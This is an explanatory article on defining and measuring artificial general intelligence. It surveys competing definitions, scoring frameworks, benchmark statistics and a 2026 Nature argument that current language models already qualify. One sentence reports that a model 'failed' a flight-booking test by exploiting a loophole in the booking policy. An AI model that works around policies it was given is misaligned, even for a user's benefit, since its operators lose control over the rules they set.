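# Can Artificial General Intelligence Be Separated from Today's AI Systems When Decisions Have to Be Made?

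## What do "narrow AI" and "artificial general intelligence" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with broad competence comparable to a human's, though researchers dispute the exact definition. Narrow AI is competent at only one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess. For decades nobody needed a precise boundary between the two, because every working system was plainly narrow. The boundary matters now because large language models can answer questions in most subjects and also write software.

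On 3 September 2026 the American company OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reported that the company presented Astra as one model that could format a legal contract, lay out a circuit board, draft a tax return and help improve a mathematical result on gaps between prime numbers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", but left users to decide whether Astra qualified as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with several conflicting definitions.

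### Models, agents and tests

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict text, and then usually to follow instructions, reason and use tools. A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units, joined by connections with adjustable strengths called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer or answers that a computer can check. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer.

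An agent is a model that takes a series of actions towards a goal, usually with tools such as a web browser. The harness, which some researchers call scaffolding, is the software around the model that controls what information it receives and retains and what actions it can take.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of real problem reports from popular Python software projects, and a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the others. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, points out that a test of an agent is always a test of the model and its harness together. Changing the harness can therefore change the score even if the model stays the same. The scoring rule can also mislead. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 "failed" one flight-booking problem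 because it found a loophole in the booking policy that got the user a better result than the test's designers had foreseen.

### Why a calculator counts as narrow

Superhuman skill at one task has never been enough for a system to be regarded as a general intelligence. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies faster and more reliably than any person. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) makes the same point about Google's search engine, which has been better at recalling facts than any individual human for at least a decade.

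Game-playing programs illustrate narrow AI's lack of generality. AlphaZero, a program from the laboratory DeepMind, used a single learning algorithm for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but it needed a separate training run and network for each game, and the network that had learned chess could not play Go. ARC Prize, a non-profit organisation that publishes AI benchmarks, wrote in 2024 that programs could beat people at poker, chess and Go, but that researchers had to build a new system for each game. That claim is slightly too strong because AlphaZero used the same algorithm for several games.

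General-purpose AI is a third category, between the chess program and AGI, and covers systems that can perform a variety of tasks. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the predecessor of the 2026 survey, cautions against confusing it with AGI and classifies several existing models as general-purpose. The line between narrow and general-purpose AI is also hard to draw. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, gives protein structure prediction as an example of a narrow capability. The 2026 safety report lists the protein model AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose, because biologists can adapt such models to predict how proteins interact or where small molecules bind to them. Whether a system does one task or many depends partly on how finely someone divides the tasks.

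### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an unstable arms race. He used the term for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reprints his definition in a list of historical definitions.

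Gubrud's use of the phrase did not catch on, and the people who later made it popular arrived at it independently. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel knew their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he asked friends for alternatives, and the researcher Shane Legg proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". An existing label, "strong AI", had two drawbacks. It implied that everything else was weak, which seemed unfair to a chess computer like Deep Blue, and philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines can have minds. "General" also usefully recalled the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel still had a reservation about the word, since no real intelligence is totally general.

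People who wanted to revive the field's original aim rallied around the label. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* describes them as an iconoclastic group who held on through a low point in AI research in the 1990s. Goertzel told Musser that anyone who talked of building real thinking machines then seemed "a nutcase". The group expected machines to pass the human level eventually, but did not make that part of the definition of AGI. A system that surpasses people in virtually all domains was, and still is, called artificial superintelligence.

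Since then the meaning has shifted in two directions, the first towards superintelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, or else are asking whether a machine is conscious. OpenAI's wording has also varied. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the term for "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work.

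Definitions of AGI have also drifted towards economic output. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI by valuable work, and a later agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly used $100 billion in profits as a test. Hanna and Bender (2025) conclude from such examples in *The Myth of AGI* that definitions mostly suit the finances of whoever offers them, or the mystique of a fringe ideology. This criticism fits the profit test well but Goertzel's usage less well, since there was hardly any money in the idea in 2002. By September 2026, Brockman was calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) quotes him in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* and concludes that the term has become marketing.

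### Three definitions

Three of the definitions in circulation are worth keeping apart, because they measure different things.

In its charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on results in the labour market, and it requires a system to work largely without supervision and to beat people rather than equal them. The charter does not limit "work" to desk work, so nursing and bricklaying presumably count, and it does not specify whether "most" refers to occupations, hours or wages. Fletcher and Khan describe one way to fill this gap, suggested by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI agent passes an "Economic Turing Test" for a job if an employer who does not know that it is an AI decides to hire it. To meet Mann's threshold, AI must pass in half of all jobs, weighted by money. However,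 he prefers to call the result "transformative AI", and a system worth hiring need not outperform the people it replaces.

The second definition concerns learning. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* defines AGI as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans". Such a system could learn the skills a person can, with about as little prior knowledge and practice. ARC Prize explicitly rejects the economic definition as a measure of intelligence, arguing that skill depends heavily on preparation. Given unlimited training data, developers can "buy" a high score on almost any task, and the score then reveals little about how the system would cope with a problem they did not anticipate. The AI researcher Joscha Bach similarly told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet. An employer could fairly reply that how a bookkeeper learned bookkeeping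 makes no difference to the accounts. Both points can be right, because the employer is judging the system's usefulness rather than its intelligence.

The third definition is informal. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses the term for a system able to learn and carry out "almost any intellectual task that a human can do". Other versions say "any" task or "most" tasks. A system that fails at one intellectual task in twenty would meet the "most" version, might meet the "almost any" version, and would not meet the "any" version. This definition leaves out physical labour, and it usually sets no limit on how much training the system may have had.

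A few imaginary systems, with a chess program for comparison, show how far the definitions diverge.

| System | OpenAI's charter | ARC Prize | "Almost any intellectual task" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chess program | No | No | No |
| An early chatbot that attempts almost anything and does much of it badly | No | No | No |
| An autonomous worker that beats staff at most paid work, but needs a million examples to learn anything new | Yes | No | Probably |
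| A fast learner that picks up any skill as quickly as a person, but has had little training so far | Not yet | Yes | Not yet |

Different definitions of AGI lead to opposite answers about whether the systems in the last two rows qualify. An economist worried about unemployment would want to know about the autonomous worker immediately, while someone who wants to know whether a system will cope when its job changes would care more about the fast learner.

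### Which human?

All three definitions compare the machine with "humans", but humans vary widely. Fletcher and Khan list several possible readings of the word: the best person at each task, a person picked at random, an average, or many people together, up to the whole of humanity.

The readings set very different standards. Most adults cannot draft a merger agreement or read a brain scan at all, so a machine that does either job poorly already outperforms the average person, though it might be useless compared with a leading specialist. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a standard between the two, the well-educated person.

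The most demanding reading of "AGI" is a machine that matches the top expert in every field. No human can do this. If skill in one field were independent of skill in another, the chance of being in the top hundredth in five fields at once would be 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, so we would expect fewer than one such person in the world's present population. Real abilities are correlated to some extent, so the true chance is higher, but the standard covers far more than five fields. Because it exceeds what any individual human can do, this standard may be one reason people move so easily from discussing AGI to discussing superintelligence.

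Some researchers respond to this difficulty by giving up the comparison with humans. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) question whether humans are truly general. They would replace AGI with the goal of building systems that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also fill in where people are incapable. This avoids the awkward assumption that human abilities mark the limits of generality, but it still measures systems against people, which raises the same question of which people to use.

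### Breadth and depth

Much of the confusion comes from treating breadth and depth as one measurement. Breadth is how many kinds of task a system can do, and depth is how well it does each. A calculator has great depth and almost no breadth. The first large language models were the reverse, since they could attempt nearly any request put into words but were barely articulate. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that this breadth already amounted to AGI, though none of the three definitions above supports that view.

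*Defining AI Agents* grades an agent's generality separately from how well it performs compared with people. Its generality scale starts with an agent that has mastered one task, such as a single game, but cannot transfer that ability even to closely related tasks. At the fourth level, an agent operates across most human cognitive domains, and at the fifth, across all of them.

In practice, breadth and depth are not quite independent, because someone has to decide how well a system must do a task before it counts as able to do it. An early chatbot is very broad if a plausible attempt is enough, but it covers hardly any tasks if the work must be good enough for a client to pay for. Any claim about breadth therefore assumes some standard of depth, which the person making the claim often doesn't state.

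Current AI systems have very strong and very weak abilities, in a pattern that does not match a human's. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* cites a framework of ten cognitive domains on which models like ChatGPT did well in mathematics and in reading and writing, but poorly in speed and in storing long-term memories. A single average hides this unevenness. For example, a system that scores 70 out of 100 in all ten domains has the same average as one that scores 100 in seven and zero in three, but the second cannot do any job that depends on one of those three. More careful measures of generality are designed to account for this.

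### When the answer would change a decision

A distinction helps a decision-maker only if knowing which side a system falls on would change what they do. A hospital considering whether to let a model draft discharge letters needs to know how often the drafts contain errors, how serious the errors are and whether a doctor would catch them. Once it knows this, learning whether the model is AGI would give it no reason to change its plan. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) reasons the same way about schools. He doubts that Astra is AGI, but thinks such a system can make the assumptions behind schooling obsolete without satisfying every philosopher's definition.

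OpenAI's conduct at the launch of Astra supports the same conclusion. The company left the question of AGI to its users. Fried reports that a much more specific finding had slowed the release: the model's hacking abilities could reach the level OpenAI calls "critical", at which a model can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

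The label matters when an action depends on it. In its charter, OpenAI promises that if another project that shares its values and concern for safety comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It says a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Anyone who wanted to hold the company to that promise would need to settle what counts as AGI using the charter's definition, which leaves "most" undefined.

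## How can the generality of a system be measured?

To decide whether a system is AGI, someone has to turn a definition of AGI into a procedure for scoring or grading the system's behaviour. Researchers have based such procedures on the theory of computation, comparisons with skilled adults, IQ testing and the statistics of benchmark scores. Different procedures can rank the same two systems in opposite orders, often because of a choice that no experiment can settle, such as how much weight to give each task.

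### Rewards in every possible environment

The most ambitious measure comes from Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", and Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they describe intelligence as an agent's ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The agent sends actions to an environment, which returns an observation and a reward, a number indicating how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, two coins are tossed repeatedly and a player wins a dollar for guessing how many will land heads. The best guess is always one if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, an intelligent player notices after a while and changes the guess. Chess fits the same scheme, as does writing a novel if someone supplies the reward.

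Legg and Hutter then add up the agent's results over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence. The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within a fixed limit. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Every extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that needs a program ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. A chess program earns rewards in the few environments that resemble chess and almost nothing elsewhere, so its total is low.

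Nobody can calculate this sum, because it has infinitely many terms and there is no general method for finding K. To confirm that a program is the shortest, we would have to rule out all the shorter ones, including some that are still running, and no procedure can always tell whether a running program will ever stop. K also depends on the programming language. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, give the example of Lisp, a language designed around lists. Environments with a list-like structure have short programs in Lisp, so they would have more weight than in another language. For agents of limited ability, the choice of language can change the scores considerably.

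Legg and Veness built a version that can be run. Their software generates random programs in a language with very few symbols, treats each program as an environment, and averages the rewards that an agent collects. Short programs come up more often by chance, which replaces the weights in the formula. The software discards programs that run too long, and an agent that acts at random scores zero. This is enough to compare simple learning programs, but the environments are small abstract puzzles. Legg and Veness acknowledged that a language resembling the real world would give more relevant scores but be far harder to develop.

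The weights are also disputed. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. The objection matters in practice because a hospital ward, which would take a very long program to simulate, would get almost no weight. An agent that was useless there could still get an excellent score.

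### Levels of performance

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, compares systems with people instead. Its grid has one column for narrow systems and one for general systems, and each row is a level of performance relative to adults who have the skill in question. The example systems in the grid are from 2023.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
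|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaZero | None |

A system must meet a level's standard on most cognitive tasks to reach that level in the general column. The same language model can therefore have one level for a particular task and another for general ability. In 2023, the best models were "competent" at short essays but only "emerging" overall.

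The grid makes it easy to state a claim precisely, but it includes no test. Morris and colleagues did not specify a list of tasks, and Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, calls their requirement of "a wide range" of tasks vague. Two evaluators could therefore test the same model on different tasks and assign it different levels.

### Ten abilities from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, does specify the abilities. It takes them from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of research into how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Each of the ten broad abilities is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 represents a well-educated adult proficient in all of them. The paper describes tasks instead of supplying a fixed dataset, so anyone can grade a system by hand using the best tests available. In a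 typical memory task, the system must recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
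| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody appears to have published all ten scores for a 2026 model. Other measures suggest that GPT-5's total is a poor guide to current systems. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which GPT-5 scores 150 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores about 162. However, the index does not show whether the newer model has acquired any long-term memory, and its units cannot be converted into the ten-ability score.

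Because the abilities are borrowed from psychology, a developer cannot choose them after seeing what its model does well. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the framework for this, but points out that covering ten domains is different from coping with new conditions. A system might do well in all ten on familiar kinds of question and still fail when the questions change.

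The weighting within the abilities is harder to defend. Planning is worth one point out of 100, the same as "pointer fluency", which might be tested by having a system draw as many circles as it can with a mouse in 20 seconds. Avoiding invented facts is worth four points. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable, and recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

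The list of ten does not follow from psychology either. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) present Google DeepMind's list, a different ten that includes attention, social cognition and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) but has no separate entries for mathematics or speed. They propose giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a demographically representative sample of adults, and seeing where each system falls in the range of human results. A representative sample sets a lower standard than the well-educated adult. Google offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five abilities that existing benchmarks covered worst, but the announcement included no model scores.

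The two frameworks also leave open whether to count help from the harness. A model without long-term memory can reread a long record of earlier work, and one that misremembers facts can search for them. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create an illusion of generality. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) takes nearly the opposite view, comparing testing a tool-using model without its tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write. Krakauer's approach is more useful for someone buying a finished product, because the buyer will get the tools too. But the buyer should still check that the workaround works after weeks of accumulated material, where Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to fail.

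### Turning ten scores into one

Suppose system A scores 90 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth, and system B scores 70 on all ten. The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by ten. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. The minimum is the lowest score. The last column of the table shows the results if A's score on the tenth ability rises from 0 to 10.

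| Rule | System A | System B | System A with 10 on its weak ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 81 | 70 | 82 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 70 | 72 |
| Minimum | 0 | 70 | 10 |

System A is more general than B by the arithmetic mean, but less general by the geometric mean or the minimum. After A improves slightly, it is also more general by the geometric mean, though it is still almost incompetent at the tenth ability. We can't determine which rule is right from the systems themselves.

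Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the arithmetic mean because it lets strengths make up for a missing ability. He uses a family of averages, ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p), in which s₁ to sₙ are the scores and p controls how far a high score can offset a low one. The result is the arithmetic mean when p is 1, and it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0 and the lowest score as p falls towards minus infinity. He averages the results for all values of p between −1 and 1, which gives GPT-4 a score of 7 and GPT-5 a score of 24.

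These numbers depend heavily on how scores of zero are treated. A single zero would make many of the averages zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. GPT-5's geometric mean is 16 if the replacement is one millionth of full marks, but it would be about 39 with one hundredth and about 4 with one trillionth. No realistic test could distinguish a success rate of one in a million from one in a trillion, so the figure of 16 carries very little information. Fourati also notes that GPT-5's score of 24 is closer to its results on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2 than its arithmetic mean is. However, percentages from tests with different tasks and scoring rules can easily be close by coincidence.

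It is better to choose a rule based on the work the system will do. If each score is the chance of getting one step right, steps succeed or fail independently, and each job requires several abilities picked at random, then A completes 51% of jobs that need three abilities and B completes 34%. A stays ahead until jobs need nine of the ten abilities. When jobs need all ten, A completes none and B completes about 3%. Under these assumptions, Fourati's concern about a missing ability is decisive only when jobs need nearly every ability or when most of them need the missing one. Most jobs could well need long-term memory, because much paid work depends on what happened last week, but most probably don't require spotting a wrong note in a melody.

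### Do the scores rise together?

Psychologists often use "general intelligence" for a pattern in test results. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and attributed the pattern to a common factor, g. Krakauer looked for the same pattern in AI models. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, but 58% of the possible scores were missing. His main analysis used the 19 models with results on all five core benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

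Krakauer used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. This combination, called the first component, accounted for 90% of the variation in his models, compared with the 40–60% typical in people.

Part of that figure comes from general improvement over time. Later models are better at nearly everything, so scores would rise together even if the skills had nothing else in common. When Krakauer removed the average improvement over time from each benchmark, the share fell to 77%, which is still high. Model size is another possible explanation. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed a large public collection of scores and concluded that the dominant factor was largely a proxy for size. A statistical model that separated size from ability fitted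 the data better and no longer had that dominant factor. The common factor may therefore reflect the resources developers put into each model rather than a single mental capacity.

The "fall" in Krakauer's title is a drop from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among those from the following six months. He attributes it to specialisation, as developers began to pursue different designs. But each group had only seven models, and the average score rose from 59% to 80% between the groups. As models approach full marks on a benchmark, their scores bunch together, which can weaken correlations even without specialisation. A steeper drop, to 64% on a set of four benchmarks, is based on only four models, and Krakauer says the data cannot confirm a second factor there.

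He also reports that skills trade off against each other once the general factor is removed, with an average correlation of −0.24 between the remainders of the five scores. This average is weaker evidence of trade-offs than it looks. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the general factor, so the remainders must add up to nearly zero for every model. If they also vary by similar amounts, their average correlation must be about −0.25 whether or not skills trade off. The correlations between particular pairs may still be informative. Competition mathematics and graduate science stay positively correlated, as do school arithmetic and programming.

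Even a perfect general factor would not mean that any model is general. Suppose three models score 2, 3 and 4 out of 100, and each gets the same score on every benchmark. The benchmarks would be perfectly correlated, but no model would do well on any of them. The method describes how scores vary across a population of models. It can help justify predicting a model's result on one benchmark from its results on others, but someone making a decision about a single system still needs its actual scores.

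### General over which tasks?

Every measure so far depends on a choice of tasks and weights. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) turns this observation into a formal argument. It defines a system's generality as its expected score, under stated limits on time, computing power and other resources, on tasks drawn from a stated distribution. The distribution lists the possible tasks and gives each a probability. Under this definition, calling a system "AGI" without naming the distribution is neither true nor false, because the statement is incomplete.

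A system's average score depends on the mix of tasks used to measure it. If a system succeeds at 90% of office tasks and 10% of laboratory tasks, its average is 82% when nine tasks in ten are office tasks, and 18% when the proportions are reversed. The choice of mix need not be arbitrary. A law firm can describe the mix of work it has, and only that mix matters to its decision. If one system does better than another at every task, it has the higher average under any mix, so the choice of mix affects the ranking only when each system is better at some task.

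Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can remove a system's AGI status. How alarming this is depends on what "small" means. If 1% of the probability moves to different tasks and scores run from 0 to 100, the average can fall by at most one point, so a system can lose the label only if it was already within one point of the threshold. If every task changes slightly, for instance through rewording, the average could collapse, because a system might fail on all the reworded versions. Such a system is mathematically possible, but only experiments can establish whether a given model behaves this way.

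Majumdar concludes that no computable procedure can certify AGI without error, and that a system cannot certify itself. The argument draws on Rice's theorem, which shows that no program can always decide correctly whether any other program's behaviour has a given property. The theorem also applies to ordinary software, yet engineers still prove that particular programs work. Where testers cannot prove a property, they can estimate it. For example, if a system solves 800 of 1,000 tasks drawn at random from a stated distribution, its true success rate on that distribution is probably between 77.5% and 82.5%. Majumdar's result rules out an infallible test that works for every system, but hospitals and ministries do not need such a test.

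Average performance still doesn't show where a system fails, which is what users most need to know. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, also define generality as expected performance over a distribution of tasks, but point out that one system may fail only on the hardest tasks while another with the same average fails on trivial ones. The first is much easier to use safely, because people can predict when it will fail. They therefore propose plotting success against difficulty and treating a system as more general when its successes are concentrated among the easier tasks and then decline cleanly. Their formula makes sense only for comparing systems of similar overall ability, because it lowers the score of a system whose successes cover a wider range of difficulty. A system that solved everything up to difficulty 4 would be rated eight times less general than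 one that solved everything up to difficulty 1.

### GPT-6 Astra and the historical tests

In September 2026, the AGI Society, a research organisation, compared one current system with tests proposed over decades. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just declared that "AGI has arrived", and Greg Brockman of OpenAI had said of it, "I do think we're there." The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition, test or standard of evidence.

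Proposed tests of generality have little in common. Alan Turing's imitation game requires a machine to pass for human in conversation. To pass the Lovelace Test, a system must create something that its designers cannot explain from the system's design. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes a "coffee test", in which a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. The researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and said that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality.

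The society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test. Astra's results came mostly from modern benchmarks and were uneven. OpenAI reported scores of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (a set of research-level mathematics problems), 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games, Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the harness. Astra had not been tested on several other proposed components of general intelligence.

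The society also insisted on assessing each system separately. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The solution came from a stronger internal model, and Astra formalised and checked the proof. Crediting Astra with the proof itself would treat the abilities of two systems as those of a single system that nobody had tested.

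Its central finding was that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". The AI researcher Toby Walsh went further, telling Information Age that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test. That seems right for any test with only one kind of task. A robot that made excellent coffee in strangers' kitchens might be unable to read a contract, while Astra can draft a contract but can't make coffee because it has no hands.

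## What is the argument that current models already have general intelligence?

There is no accepted test for AGI, so anyone arguing that it has arrived must do so another way. The most developed argument, published in Nature in February 2026, is that people have never needed such a test to recognise general intelligence in each other, and that the evidence they normally rely on now suggests that large language models have it too. Others had already reached similar conclusions about much weaker models.

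### Two claims from 2023

As Krakauer recounts, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft showed in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* that OpenAI's GPT-4 could solve new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. The word "sparks" suggested only a beginning. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig went further in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They admitted that the best models of 2023 had many flaws, but predicted that people would recognise them decades later as the first true examples of AGI.

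In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2023) replied that breathless predictions about AGI were not new and still not true. GPT-4 later scored 27 out of 100 on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale of ten abilities, which supports the more cautious reading.

### The argument step by step

The Nature article is by two philosophers, Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. The reasoning of Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, runs roughly as follows:

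1. Individual humans have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every task, a humanlike mind or superhuman ability.
3. We recognise general intelligence in other people from their behaviour, and some behaviour is stronger evidence than other behaviour.
4. Current large language models already provide stronger evidence than we demand of a person.
5. The best explanation of this evidence is that the models have general intelligence.

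They begin with the informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, then refine it to "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities". They illustrate what counts as sufficient with clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which lack it. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on a philosophy news site, quotes their admission that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. This is a reasonable way to use a vague word, since we can tell a heap of sand from a single grain without agreeing on how many grains make a heap. It works less well for a system that resembles a human expert in some respects and a calculator in others.

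The argument assumes that humans have general intelligence, but it loses little if they are not truly general, as some researchers, including Goldfeder and colleagues, suspect. Erika Johnson, in an article for the University of California, quotes Chen's conclusion that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". If people are only partly general, the argument still implies that the models are about as general as people.

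Johnson also explains why the list of requirements is so short. General intelligence can't require perfection, because people make mistakes even in their own specialities, or universal mastery, because no individual can do every cognitive task. It needn't resemble the human brain, which is only one way to build a mind, or surpass humans, which is the mark of superintelligence.

The evidence comes in three levels.

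| Level | Typical evidence | Do current models meet it, according to Chen and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test (roughly, school level) | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | No, but very few humans do either |

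For the lowest level, Johnson cites an experiment from March 2025 in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they took the real humans for human. A machine can't be more human than a human, so the judges must have been responding partly to style, which is a reason to distrust the test. Olympiad results are better evidence, because the problems are new each year and experts can check the answers. "Practical reasoning" has no equally clear test, although it matters most to many employers. The top level has become closer since February, because the Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI produced with an unreleased model in September is arguably a breakthrough of the required kind.

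The last step is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for the evidence. When a colleague solves a difficult problem, we infer that she is intelligent without examining her brain, and Chen and colleagues argue that we should treat machines the same way. The main rival hypothesis is that a model has a huge stock of knowledge and practised skills but little general ability.

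Correlations between benchmark scores can't show which of these hypotheses is correct. Krakauer describes Ilić and Gignac's analysis of 591 models on 12 benchmarks, in which a single factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores. Ilić and Gignac called this factor "achievement" instead of intelligence, because it resembled accumulated knowledge and they found little sign of an ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Their analysis is from 2024 and predates most models now in use. Krakauer adds that models share much of their training data and that developers optimise for well-known benchmarks, either of which could make scores rise together.

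### Parrots, world models, bodies and agency

Chen and colleagues also answer several familiar objections, including the "stochastic parrot" objection that language models only recombine patterns from their training data and so must fail on truly new problems. Success on new olympiad problems is evidence against that prediction. Critics could reply that such problems are not new enough, but Chen and colleagues think that demanding revolutionary discoveries would hold machines to a higher standard than people. In the philosophers' discussion at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), one commenter adds that "recombining" is hard to define. If it means staying between known examples, almost no new input to a large network qualifies, because the network represents inputs in so many dimensions. Experiments are needed to determine how far models can depart from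 their training.

Another objection is that the models lack a "world model", an internal representation of how things work. Chen and colleagues answer that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. A system that can explain what happens to a cake without eggs has a model of baking to that extent. Ali Hasan points out at Daily Nous that this answer conflicts with the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese Room" argument, which Chen and colleagues don't address. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rulebook. He concluded that someone can answer correctly without any understanding.

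A more practical doubt is whether the predictions are reliable outside familiar text. A commenter at Leiter Reports describes a test by the statistician Gary Smith, who asked models to draw a possum and label its body parts. They drew the possum well, but the labels were mostly random. For example, "ear" pointed to a foot. Another commenter attributed this to image components that developers had attached to finished language models, and expected the problem to disappear within one to three years. That seems plausible, but until then a publisher of anatomy textbooks would have to check every label.

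Chen and colleagues reply to the objection that intelligence needs a body by arguing that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. They add that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. Daniel Story, writing at Daily Nous, finds this inconsistent with their definition of general intelligence. The definition refers to the cognitive tasks that humans can do, and he argues that some of those involve controlling a body, so the alien might be intelligent without having *general* intelligence. Chen and colleagues could point to the word "almost" in their definition, but their conclusion would then cover only work that someone can do through text, images and software, which leaves out much of nursing and plumbing.

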